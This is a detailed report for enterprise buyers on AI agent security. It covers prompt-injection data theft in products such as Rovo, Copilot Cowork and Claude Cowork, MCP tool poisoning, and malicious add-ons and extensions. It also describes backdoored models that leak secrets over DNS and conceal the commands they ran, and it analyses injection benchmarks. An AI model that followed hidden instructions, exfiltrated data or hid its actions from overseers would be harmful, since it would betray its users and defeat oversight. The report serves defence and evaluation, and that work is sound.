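PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* reports a similar failure in Copilot Cowork, another Microsoft product. The hostile text came in an add-on, and the agent could send the attacker Outlook mail, SharePoint files and chat history.

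According to Faisal, Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. That is fair about the injection classifier, which failed in both 2025 and 2026. It is less informative about Copilot's overall risk, because nobody outside Microsoft knows how many attacks the defences stopped, and Cato benefits if customers think Microsoft's protection isn't enough.

### Atlassian Rovo

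Atlassian's Rovo is an agent that works across the company's products, including Jira, which tracks tasks, and Confluence, which stores internal documents. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack that gets data out through Rovo's own web requests.

The victim finds a guide to organising tasks online, uploads it to Rovo and asks for help with some Jira tickets. Hidden text in the guide gets Rovo to collect tickets and Confluence documents and add their contents to a web address on the attacker's site. Rovo then opens the address without asking for approval. Its tool for opening pages didn't check whether the agent had made up the address, a sign that the address may contain data. If the victim returns to the chat later, they see the suggested changes to the tickets and no trace of the theft.

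PromptArmor calls the attack zero-click, which is accurate if uploading a file found online counts as ordinary use, though EchoLeak required less from the victim. The researchers say the hostile text could also arrive in a support ticket or through a connector, in which case the victim would have to do less.

The most useful finding for administrators is that turning off web search in Rovo didn't prevent the attack, although they could reasonably have expected it to. The setting removed Rovo's ability to search but left the tool that opens search results. Rovo also displayed images in its answers, which gave attackers a second possible channel for getting data out. PromptArmor links to five other cases of that kind from its own research, including Superhuman's email assistant and Hugging Face's chat product.

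PromptArmor reported the flaws to Atlassian on 23 May 2026. Atlassian assigned a case number and thanked the researchers, but did not answer their follow-up messages for more than two months. PromptArmor then published its findings, stating that Rovo was still vulnerable. This was around the start of August, so companies that use Rovo should ask Atlassian whether it has since fixed the flaws. The evidence is weaker than for the Copilot flaws because it comes only from PromptArmor, which sells assessments of AI products, without a fix or detailed reply from Atlassian to confirm it.

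### The user as the channel at bunq

A test of the AI assistant in bunq's banking app shows how an attack can succeed without sending data anywhere itself. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe the test, which their security company, Blue41, carried out. The assistant answers customers' questions about their accounts. Blue41 describes bunq as Europe's second-largest digital bank, with more than 20 million customers.

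The researchers sent a customer €0.02 and put hostile instructions in the transfer's description, which the sender writes. When the customer asked to see recent transactions, the assistant retrieved this transfer with the rest and followed the instructions. It showed the customer what looked like a genuine request from the bank to reconfirm their identity.

Such a message is more convincing than a phishing email because it appears inside the bank's own app, in reply to the customer's question, and can mention real transactions. The attacker doesn't need the customer's email address or access to their phone, and a two-cent payment is enough to add an entry to the account history.

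The bank's guardrails caught cruder attempts but missed this one because the description looked much like ordinary transaction data when the filter examined it alone. It became dangerous only when the model read it as part of the context. Microsoft's classifier had the same difficulty with the EchoLeak email.

The user-as-channel attack changes one of the four conditions for a leak, because the secret no longer has to be within the tool's reach, as it did in the EchoLeak case. The attacker can use the assistant to ask the user for something the assistant has never had, such as a password, so limiting the assistant's access to data doesn't protect that secret. An assistant that can't send mail or load pictures could still tell the analyst that the acquisition contract is locked and ask them to sign in again at an address the outsider controls.

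The theft requires the customer to act on the false message, so only the message's delivery meets the definition of zero-click. Blue41 showed that the message could reach a customer, but did not measure how many customers would act on it.

Vissers and Van hamme discussed several remedies with the bank, including keeping unneeded transaction fields away from the model and restricting links in its answers. They then confirmed that bunq's changes had fixed the problem, but they give no dates for the report or the fix. They conclude that guardrails alone are not enough and that companies should also monitor how an assistant behaves. The bunq result supports their conclusion about guardrails. Their advice on monitoring also serves Blue41's commercial interests.

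### New functions and old controls

Copilot gained more ways to leak data as Microsoft added features. EchoLeak used the formatting of answers, and by the time of ReLeak the assistant could also leak data through the files it wrote and the code it ran. Faisal concludes that every new capability gives data a new way out. That is probably a good working assumption for a buyer, but it explains only part of the record, because an old channel also kept reopening. Pictures in answers were a channel in all three Copilot disclosures, and Bing was the intermediary in two of them.

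The old route kept reopening because each safeguard controlled only a single step. The browser's policy reasonably permitted a request to Bing, and Bing fetched a picture from the web, as it was designed to. Neither could detect that the address contained a line from an internal email. If a browser may contact a service that may contact anyone, the browser can in effect contact anyone. The same reasoning applies to the file attack, which involved no browser, so the browser's policy was irrelevant.

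Permissions have a similar limit. As Tamilselvan points out, permission to retrieve a document does not include permission to share it outside the organisation. In these attacks, nothing effectively checked where the data went.

The number of channels matters even if the vendor secures each one fairly well. Suppose a product has n channels, and c₁ to cₙ are the chances that each has an undiscovered flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one channel is open is

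C = 1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂) … (1 − cₙ)

If each channel independently had a 5% chance of an opening (an invented figure), a product with five channels would have a 23% chance of at least one opening, and a product with eight would have a 34% chance. The vendor would have to reduce the chance per channel to about 3.2% to bring the total back to 23%. Real flaws aren't independent, since one service such as Bing can undermine several safeguards at once. But the calculation shows why a vendor can improve every safeguard and still have a leakier product after a year of adding functions.

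Customers could do little about most of these flaws. Ravia believed that no setting an administrator could change would have prevented EchoLeak, and Rovo had a relevant setting that didn't work as expected. Microsoft made its repairs on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install but had to wait. EchoLeak stayed open for about four months after Aim reported it. For ReLeak, Microsoft took four to seven weeks to repair the sandbox and about 12 to 16 weeks to repair the other two channels.

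Tamilselvan advises security teams to review what each component is allowed to do at every point where it passes data to the next, especially where one assistant can read sensitive records, create documents and run code. Customers can't inspect most of these handovers inside Microsoft's cloud. But before turning on a new function, they can ask which other services will open, scan or fetch the assistant's output, and whether those services can contact outside addresses.

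## When the tool or one of its parts is hostile

In EchoLeak and ReLeak, an outsider wrote the hostile text, and the Microsoft product that read it was not itself malicious. A company can also lose data through a product, or part of one, that somebody made or altered to steal it. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that prompt injection, a hostile add-on and hidden behaviour in a model can all produce the same record of actions, although investigators need different evidence to establish each one and companies need different remedies.

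| Case | Does the theft need prompt injection? | What the customer may be able to detect |
|---|---|---|
| An honest tool reads hostile content | Yes | The hostile email or page, if it still exists |
| An honest tool has a hostile add-on | Sometimes, since some add-ons copy the data themselves | A changed version, an unexpected recipient, an unapproved extension |
| An attacker breaks into the vendor | No | Odd use of the vendor's access, in the logs of the connected system |
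| The model has hidden behaviour trained into it | No | Unexplained tool calls and network traffic, but almost nothing in the answers |

The analyst's mailbox is an example of the top row. The company might find the outsider's email afterwards, but it would see little of the theft if the data left through the vendor's servers, as in Cato's file attack.

### Tool descriptions that carry instructions

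To use a tool, a model needs a description of what the tool does. When a company connects an MCP server, the server supplies a description of each tool, and the software around the model puts that text into the context. Even an honest description is partly an instruction, for example to look up a customer's number before requesting an order. The model therefore can't treat descriptions as mere data, even though whoever runs the server writes them.

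Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning" for attacks that hide instructions in these descriptions. Invariant, which sells security software for agents, built a server with a tool that supposedly added two numbers, and connected it to the coding agent Cursor. The tool's description also included instructions to read files containing login keys and pass their contents to the tool as an extra input, which Cursor's agent did. Because the server receives whatever the model puts in a call, the call sent it the keys. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the approval window didn't show the full input, so the user couldn't see the keys.

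Invariant classifies tool poisoning as a special form of indirect prompt injection. It is easier for the attacker than sending an email in one respect, because the tool's description is in the context whenever the tool is available. The description doesn't have to be retrieved, and the attacker doesn't have to guess what the analyst will ask.

In a second experiment, Invariant connected Cursor to two servers, a trusted one that could send email and a hostile one that again offered a tool for adding numbers. The hostile tool's description contained instructions to redirect outgoing mail, and the agent sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. The agent never had to call the hostile tool, so a log of its tool calls would show only the trusted one. In the analyst's company, a hostile calculator tool could change where the official email connector sends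 the acquisition contract.

A server can also change its descriptions after the user has approved them. Invariant recommends that products show users the complete text, limit more strictly the data that passes between servers, and "pin" each tool, which means recording a fingerprint of the approved version and refusing any other. Invariant gives no success rates, and its results come from Cursor as it was in April 2025, so they are weak evidence of how often a current model would obey. Pinning is still useful because it doesn't depend on the model. But if the server runs on somebody else's computer, pinning can miss a change to the program behind the description when the description itself stays the same.

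### The postmark-mcp server

A hostile add-on can steal data without influencing the model. Postmark sends email for other software, and its owner maintains official code for an MCP server that lets agents use the service. In September 2025, Koi, a company that sells software for vetting add-ons, reported that a developer had copied this code and published it under the same name, postmark-mcp, on npm, a public library of software packages. Koi counted fifteen versions that worked properly before version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's server. Koi called it the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

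The model received no malicious instruction. It asked the tool to send an email, and the email reached the intended recipient. Training the model to resist injection or filtering its context would therefore not have helped. A log of outgoing mail would have helped, because the extra recipient appeared there.

Koi admits that its estimate of 300 affected organisations is a guess. It assumed that a fifth of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. If each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day, the developer would have received 3,000 to 15,000 emails daily. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the hostile version to 17 September and puts downloads before the package's removal at more than 1,643, barely above Koi's figure for one week. A single team or automated system can also download a package many times. Koi names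 no victims, and the real number could be well below 300.

The developer deleted the package from npm without answering Koi's questions. This stopped new installations, but existing ones would keep copying mail until someone removed them.

### Skills from strangers

A skill is a file that gives an agent instructions for a kind of task, and users often get skills from other people. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a theft through a skill in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for everyday office work. PromptArmor published it in January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview.

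In the demonstration, the user gives Cowork a folder of confidential property files, uploads a skill found online, and asks Cowork to analyse the files using the skill. Hidden text in the skill gets Cowork to upload the largest file it can find to the attacker's own Anthropic account without asking for approval. The stolen file contains financial figures and parts of social security numbers.

Cowork ran its code in an environment that blocked most outside addresses. But Anthropic's service was on the permitted list, as Willison (2026) noted, and an attacker can have an account there. The list restricted which service received the file, but not whose account it went to. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, had already reported this flaw in Claude's chat product. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic had acknowledged the flaw but not fixed it.

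PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, for the main demonstration. In a separate test, it got the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 to leak customer records, using a hostile technical guide instead of the skill. PromptArmor gives no success rate for either test, and Anthropic has released newer models since. Anthropic had warned users to keep sensitive files away from Cowork and to watch for suspicious actions. PromptArmor agrees with Willison that it isn't fair to ask this of people who aren't programmers.

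In May 2026, PromptArmor took files from a Microsoft product in a similar way. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* explains that the agent could send emails and Teams messages to its own user without approval. These messages could contain external images, so opening a message could send data to the attacker. Willison (2026) notes that this data could include links for downloading the user's files. PromptArmor reports a high success rate against the leading models of the time, including Claude Opus 4.7.

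In principle, malicious skills are harder to defend against than malicious emails, because the user wants the agent to follow skills. Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would have good reason to treat a skill as instructions.

### Browser extensions that copied conversations

A browser extension can copy an assistant's answers without being connected to the assistant. OX Security's *900K Users Compromised* describes two Chrome extensions that offered a sidebar for chatting with AI models and imitated a legitimate product from the company AITOPIA. One had more than 600,000 users and a "Featured" badge from Google, and the other had more than 300,000. They asked for permission to collect anonymous analytics, but they copied users' ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations and the addresses of all open tabs, and sent everything to the attackers every 30 minutes.

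OX reported the extensions to Google on 29 December 2025, and SecurityWeek's *Chrome Extensions With 900,000 Downloads Caught Stealing AI Chats* reported that they were no longer in the Chrome store. In March 2026, Microsoft reported activity from them in more than 20,000 enterprise tenants (organisations' accounts in its cloud). It also found that updates turned data collection back on for users who had declined it, and that some AI-driven browsers had downloaded the extensions without explicit approval.

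The 900,000 figure refers to installations, and a large company could be among the 20,000 because a single employee had the extension, so neither figure measures how many secrets were stolen. Still, this is far more exposure than any demonstration against Copilot can show, and the attackers didn't need prompt injection.

Such an extension reads the page the browser displays. If the analyst asks ChatGPT about the acquisition contract, the extension can read both the question and the answer, however well the model resists attack. Employers can control this risk better than they could control the Copilot flaws. They can restrict which extensions their browsers accept, list the ones already installed, and search network logs for traffic to the attackers' known servers.

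### When an attacker breaks into the vendor

Drift is an AI chat tool that companies use to talk to customers. Many of these companies had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, and each connection gave Drift an access token like the ones ChatGPT's apps use.

Between March and June 2025, an attacker had access to the GitHub account where Drift's owner, Salesloft, kept code. According to The Record, the attacker spent months exploring the company's systems and eventually took customers' tokens from Drift's Amazon cloud environment.

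According to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the thefts, the attacker used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August to export large volumes of data from companies' Salesforce accounts. The attacker then searched the data for passwords and cloud keys that might open other systems. The attacker also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts connected to Drift. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the Drift tokens on 20 August. On 28 August, Google advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised, whichever system it opened.

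Google told The Hacker News (2025) in August that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The Hacker News (2025) later reported that 22 companies had confirmed by September that the breach affected them. The true figure probably lies between the two, since some of the 700 may have lost nothing and some victims will not have disclosed the breach.

The attack did not involve Drift's AI. Keeping tokens out of a model's context protects them from someone who can manipulate the model, but not from someone who gains access to where the vendor stores them. The attacker's requests to Salesforce carried a valid token from an app that the customer had approved. The attacker deleted the query jobs, but the logs survived. Larsen and colleagues advise companies to check those logs for unusual activity by the Drift connection and for access through Tor, a network that hides where a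 user is.

A smaller tool can give an attacker the same kind of access. Vercel (2026), a company that hosts websites, traced a breach to Context.ai, an AI tool that one of its employees used. The attacker used Context.ai to reach the employee's Google Workspace account, then gained further access from there. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), the incident did not affect its current enterprise customers, whose versions run in their own environments, but may have affected some users of its consumer product. An employer whose staff used the consumer product at work could therefore still have been exposed.

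### Models with hidden behaviour

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained a model to show only under a chosen condition. Otherwise the model works normally. Backdoors are a concern mostly with open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, alter and republish.

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes an April 2026 experiment called Back-Reveal, in which three models were altered to leak user data when a question contained a trigger. The models were Qwen2.5-7B, the 12-billion-parameter Mistral NeMo, and gpt-oss-20b. The trigger was a word or combination of words that people in a particular field would naturally use. When it appeared, the agent looked up what it had stored about the user and sent that information to the attacker's server in what looked like an ordinary search, while still giving the user a helpful answer.

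Zhang and Pei tested this in three fields, livestreaming, medical care and education, with 1,000 triggering questions for each version of each model. The agent looked up the data and tried to send it in 94.3% to 98.8% of single attempts. On 5,000 general questions, the behaviour was triggered by accident at most 1.2% of the time when the trigger was one word, and at most 0.3% when it required two or more. Scores on a standard conversation test fell by less than 1%, so a buyer comparing models would notice nothing wrong.

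The attacker's server could also reply with text that led the agent to ask the user for more personal details. Zhang and Pei estimate that this could extract nearly eight of ten details in five turns. They calculated that figure from other measurements, assuming the user keeps answering, and call it an upper bound.

In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026), researchers at the software security company JFrog, altered Qwen3-8B to leak a secret without needing a particular trigger word. The model acted at the start of any conversation in which it could run commands on a computer. It read a fake password-like secret that the researchers had planted in the agent's environment and sent it out through DNS, the system that looks up the network address behind a name.

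The researchers tested five formats for calling tools under nine conditions, and the altered model did what an attacker would want in all 45 combinations. In 25 of them, it attempted the theft. In the other 20, the theft was impossible, for instance because there was no network or no secret, and the model stayed quiet or failed without drawing attention to itself. System prompts that forbade such commands made no difference in any of 20 trials. When the researchers asked the model what it had run, its answers never revealed it. The unaltered Qwen3-8B showed none of this behavior in 24 trials.

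This model would have seemed harmless when tested as a plain chatbot, because it misbehaved only when it could run commands. Scanning the file would also have missed the alteration, because scanners look for program code that runs when a computer loads the model, and this file contained none. The alteration took about three hours of training on one workstation, so cost would deter few attackers.

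### What the laboratory results assume about the network

Both experiments depend on a channel through which data can leave. In Back-Reveal, the agent can read stored information about the user and send requests to any address on the internet. Zhang and Pei consider this setup common among companies that run open-weight models themselves, but accept that strict control of outgoing connections would reduce the exposure. In their tests, filtering the text that searches returned did not stop the theft, which is unsurprising because the stolen data were in the outgoing request.

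Haryati and Zychlinski assume much less. In one test a firewall blocked everything except DNS, and the secret still got out in five of the six tool formats they tried. A sandbox that "blocks the internet" but looks up names through public DNS would not have contained this model. When they allowed lookups only for approved names, the model still tried to send the secret, but it never left. The log also recorded the refused lookups, where an administrator could have noticed them. Cutting off the network completely also worked. The attack also requires software that carries out the model's first command without asking anyone, and a secret within its reach.

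Matsuoka points out that a model on an isolated computer can't "phone home" on its own, however it was trained. With a hosted service, though, the provider already receives every prompt a company sends and wouldn't need a backdoor to keep copies.

Matsuoka also warns against treating such experiments as evidence that any released model is malicious. In both studies, the researchers themselves altered the models. JFrog tested only one small model, in one agent setup, with six opening messages. The results show that the attack is feasible and takes few resources, but not how many altered models are in circulation.

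### What a buyer can check or demand

A buyer can find out who publishes each add-on and install it only through a link on that company's own website. This would have kept people away from the fake postmark-mcp even while it was working properly. Administrators can then keep the add-on at the approved version until they have reviewed an update. They should also demand to see all the text the add-on puts into the model's context. Approval windows should show the recipient and full contents of an action, because otherwise employees can't judge what they are approving.

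Salesloft's breach suggests what to ask about tokens. CyberScoop noted in September 2025 that the company had not explained how the attacker got into its GitHub account or why it kept the tokens in its cloud environment. A customer can raise such matters before signing:

- Where does the vendor keep customers' tokens, and who can read them?
- How soon do they expire, and can the customer cancel them without the vendor's help?
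- Do they work from any computer, or only from the vendor's own servers?
- Which records does the tool need, and can its access stop there?

The question about computers would have mattered with Drift, since some of the attacker's requests came through Tor. A contract can also set a deadline for telling customers about a break-in. This is useful, but the deadline normally runs from when the vendor discovers the break-in, and the attacker first entered Salesloft's GitHub account about five months before anyone cancelled the tokens. Buyers should also ask which reported flaws the vendor has not fixed, since Anthropic released Cowork with a flaw that a researcher had already described.

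If the product uses an open-weight model, the vendor should be able to identify the exact file and everyone who has altered it. Matsuoka disregards the country a model comes from, because anyone who later adapts, compresses or repackages it could add a backdoor.

The buyer should test the model with the same tools it will have at work, and record every tool call and outgoing connection, including name lookups. Ordinary test questions may trigger a backdoor by accident. Zhang and Pei measured rates of 0.2% to 0.3% for two-word conditions. At those rates, if each question is independent, 1,000 ordinary questions would have an 86% to 95% chance of setting off the hidden behaviour at least once. At 0.1%, the rate for the longest conditions, the chance would be 63%. Because the answers look normal, someone has to check the record of tool calls. Software can do some of this checking. Haryati and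 Zychlinski cite an experiment with another backdoor, SilentCall, in which a monitor that checked each call before it ran caught every tested instance, with a false alarm rate of 1.73%.

A buyer can test the tool with little effort by connecting it to a dummy account, planting fake passwords there that nobody has a reason to use, and watching for attempts to log in with them. Cancelling the tool's token at the end shows whether it loses access. A server like postmark-mcp would have passed this trial while its versions were still clean, so it makes sense to leave some fake passwords in place after the real work begins.

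## How often models obey in tests, and what training and filtering change

A dummy account with fake passwords may go months without a real attack, so a buyer learns little from a clean log about how the model would react to one. Researchers find out faster by attacking a model hundreds or thousands of times and counting how often it obeys. The attack success rate is the share of test attacks that reach the attacker's goal. It corresponds mostly to O in the formula for a leak, the chance that the model obeys hostile text already in its context, because most tests make sure that the model reads the text.

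The rate at which a model obeys means very little unless the test conditions are known. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the test results released with the model in September, gives rates from 0.07% to 57% of attempts for this one model.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working through a computer's screen, adaptive attacker | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
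| Browsing, attacks written against an older model | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |
| Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger adaptive attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |

*Anthropic's results with its safeguards against prompt injection turned off.*

The last two columns can differ widely for the same test. In the first coding test, fewer than one attempt in ten worked, but the attacker eventually succeeded in more than three quarters of the scenarios.

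### What moves the rate

Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success, but by less than they would if each attempt were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test of "very strong" attacks by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for weaknesses. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had been an independent 4.7% chance, the success rate would have been about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. Presumably the attacks worked easily in some scenarios and almost never in others. The single-attempt rate is therefore not enough to calculate the rate for 100 attempts.

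A model's resistance to attack also depends on the task. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding test that allowed 200 attempts. When it worked through a graphical interface, by viewing a screen and clicking, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Fable 5.1, by contrast, had its worst results in coding. Even a perfect coding score is therefore weak evidence that an agent can safely handle a company's mail.

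The attacker's effort probably makes the largest difference. Gray Swan's attacking program, Shade, learns from its earlier attempts. Gray Swan trained it on 40 coding scenarios against older Claude models, then ran it on the same scenarios against newer ones. With 200 attempts per scenario, 2.68% of attempts worked on Claude Opus 5. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer, on more varied attacks, and 90.93% of its attempts worked against the same model in the same scenarios.

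Anthropic calls this a "highly permissive threat model" because the attacker practised on the same scenarios used in the test. Real attackers usually don't know how a company has set up its agent, and repeated attempts may get them noticed. These are fair reasons not to read 91% as a forecast, but they don't make the 2.68% more reliable, since that figure came from an attacker with the same advantages and less training.

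*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of jailbreaking a model so that it reliably helps with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were not jailbroken.

Finally, the rate depends on what counts as success. Gray Swan ran a three-week public competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models, in 41 scenarios that included email assistants and coding agents. An attack counted only if the agent both did the harmful thing and hid it from the user. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates for individual models ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Requiring concealment makes sense for studying attacks that nobody notices, but it means an attack would count as a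 failure if the analyst's assistant emailed the acquisition contract to a stranger and then mentioned it in the summary.

Jailbreak tests are also difficult because someone must judge whether an answer is harmful. *Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covered 7,826 harmful requests and used a majority vote of three AI models to confirm each apparent success. The strongest method, an automated search that repeatedly refines its more promising attempts, got harmful answers from Claude Opus 4.8 on 11.5% of the requests. A later edition, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), added Fable 5.1 and required four of five judges to agree.

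That change can matter a good deal. Suppose each judge wrongly calls a harmless answer harmful 10% of the time, independently of the others. At least two of three judges would make the mistake together in 2.8% of cases, and at least four of five in about 0.05%. With thousands of answers to judge, the looser rule could produce a noticeable number of successes that never happened. (Real judges tend to share their mistakes, so the gain would be smaller than this.)

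### FrontierBreach

Most of these tests concern coding, browsing or harmful questions. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, from November 2026, is closer to what an enterprise AI tool does. PromptArmor sells security services and promotes the benchmark partly on how often the attacks succeed, so it has an interest in high success rates.

The tasks come from GDPval, a collection of professional work tasks that OpenAI published in 2025. In one FrontierBreach task, the agent has to analyse a bond portfolio and recommend a trading strategy. PromptArmor's software adds hostile content to the original task, modelling it on attacks that the company's researchers found in real products. The attacker may want to steal data, install ransomware (which locks files until the owner pays) or change a system without permission. PromptArmor uses a fixed test, rather than an AI judge, to decide whether the attack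 reached its goal.

PromptArmor labels its results "k=5". The letter k usually means the number of attempts, so each test involves five, but the label doesn't specify how they are combined. The rate could be the share of all attempts that worked, or the share of scenarios in which at least one of five worked. If attempts are independent, a 10% success rate per attempt gives a 41% chance of at least one success in five, whereas a 10% chance of at least one success in five means a single attempt works only about 2% of the time. The percentages on the leaderboard all match counts out of 210, which is equally consistent with 42 scenarios run five times each and with 210 scenarios.

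| Model | Attack success rate (k=5) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | 0.2–4.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | 1.4–7.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | 3.8–11.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | 5.8–14.2% |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% | 10.1–20.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | 24.8–38.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 26.6–40.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | 26.6–40.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | 42.9–57.1% |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | 87.4–95.4% |

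*Ten of the 22 models on PromptArmor's leaderboard.*

The intervals show how far chance alone could have moved each result. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are too close for the test to separate them. Gemini 4 Carbon did better than Fable 5.2 in this test, and both did far better than Grok 4.5. The average was 34.9% across the 21 models that PromptArmor tested before it added Carbon.

The intervals don't cover the larger uncertainty about whether different attacks would give the same order. PromptArmor also ran every model at medium effort, which limits how long a model reasons, and a customer may use another setting.

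GPT-5.6 Sol did well in FAR.AI's jailbreak test, but a third of PromptArmor's prompt injection attacks succeeded against it. The results are consistent because a model that is very good at refusing to discuss nerve agents can still follow instructions in a document to upload a client's files.

### The developers' own figures

Anthropic also reports results for Fable 5.1 on a benchmark that Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes and several developers. It consists of 1,804 attacks from public competitions, chosen because they worked on many models. The attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, they succeeded in 9.2% of cases against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and in 24% to 53% against most others.

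In October, OpenAI published test results for two of its GPT-6 models in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. About one direct attack in 10,000 therefore worked, compared with nearly three indirect attacks in 100. The indirect rate is the relevant one for an assistant that reads a stranger's email. The Gemini 4 rates above come from PromptArmor, not Google.

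These figures are not directly comparable because the attacks, the attempts and the tasks all differ. They therefore don't show that Fable 5.1, at 1.0%, is safer than GPT-6 Sol, at 2.87%, or that Fable became ten times worse between versions 5.1 and 5.2.

The same model can score very differently in two tests by the same company. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.5% in Gray Swan's competition and 4.7% with one attempt in Gray Swan's test of very strong attacks. The competition counted all participants' attempts, including clumsy ones, and also required concealment. Opus 5's rate also rose between versions of one benchmark. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts. Anthropic's September results give 4.8% for the same number of attempts, after nine scenarios and 670 attacks were added to the benchmark.

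The test conditions also differ between models. Contestants tailor their attacks to the models in a competition, so those models later do worse on a benchmark made from the attacks. Anthropic therefore leaves them out of its comparison, but a new model still has an advantage because nobody wrote these attacks for it. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protections against injection, but Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra protection.

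Sometimes the model named in a test result isn't the one that answered. Anthropic runs a classifier that detects risky cybersecurity requests and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the first Shade coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that were sent to Fable 5.1 and received a valid response, and every successful attack was against Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, it answered about 64%, and again every successful attack was against it. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

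The 56.87% figure therefore mostly describes Opus 4.8, but it is still the right one for a customer, who gets whichever model the product selects. A safeguard against one danger had made the product more vulnerable to another, and Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. The clean record on 2,826 requests is encouraging but not quite a fair test of Fable 5.1, because the classifier had already removed the requests that looked most suspicious.

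Another vendor's test produces a different ranking of the big developers. Taktile (2026) attacked 16 models in an underwriting workflow, where an agent assesses applications. OpenAI's GPT models resisted 99.6% of attacks on average and Gemini models 85.3%, and the small GPT-5 Mini did much better than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two Gemini 4 models are at the top of PromptArmor's leaderboard from a few months later. Google may well have improved its models, but the tests also used different tasks and attacks, and nobody can tell how much of the change is due to each.

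VentureBeat examined what four developers disclose and found that they differ on most of the points a buyer would need to compare them. Meta, for example, publishes results for separate protective software but not for its models alone. A company choosing between products would learn more by running the same set of attacks on each one, in its own workflow, with the same number of attempts.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

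Developers reduce how often models obey malicious instructions in three main ways. They can train the model to resist them, label untrusted text as untrusted, or screen that text before the model acts on it.

To teach a model the instruction hierarchy, the developer prepares conversations in which instructions from different levels conflict. In one, the user asks for a summary of an email, and the email contains a request for a copy of the address book. Training rewards the model for writing the summary without sharing the address book. Other examples contain no conflict, so that the model doesn't learn to ignore every instruction in a document. For example, a user may want to follow a recipe, whose instructions also come from a lower level.

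After many such examples, the model tends to rank sources without anyone spelling out the conflict, but no rule forces it to. GPT-6 Sol's direct and indirect scores may differ because the conflict is clearer in direct attacks. A user who tells the model to ignore its system prompt openly contradicts that prompt, while an email can ask for something that fits the task, as the reframed pages in the Framing Gap study did.

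### Marking untrusted text

With marking, the software puts a label around all outside text, and the system prompt tells the model to treat labelled text only as content, not as instructions. Some versions also alter the text, for example by putting a special character between all its words, so that the whole passage is marked. The model needs no retraining, so a company that builds its own agent can add marking in an afternoon.

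Taktile found that its own marking system, which it sells, substantially improved resistance in the underwriting test. The finding is still plausible, because a model trained to rank sources can do so only if it can tell where each piece of text came from.

But the label is still text, so an outsider can forge it just like a role marker unless the software chooses a new random label each time. Ye and colleagues found that writing style can outweigh a genuine marker in the model's internal state, which is a harder problem to address. ASIDE marks data more strongly by rotating its embeddings, which an outsider can't forge, but a customer can't add it to someone else's model.

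### Classifiers that screen the input

A classifier is a separate model, usually a small one, that scores incoming text on how closely it resembles an attack. If the score passes a threshold, the software removes the text, warns the main model or stops. Microsoft's classifier missed the EchoLeak and ReLeak emails.

The classifier's threshold is a compromise between missing attacks and flagging harmless emails. Suppose one email in 10,000 is hostile, and the classifier catches 95% of hostile emails but wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million emails, it would catch 95 of the 100 hostile ones and flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. Employees would soon lose patience with the false alarms, and the vendor would have to raise the threshold and let more attacks through.

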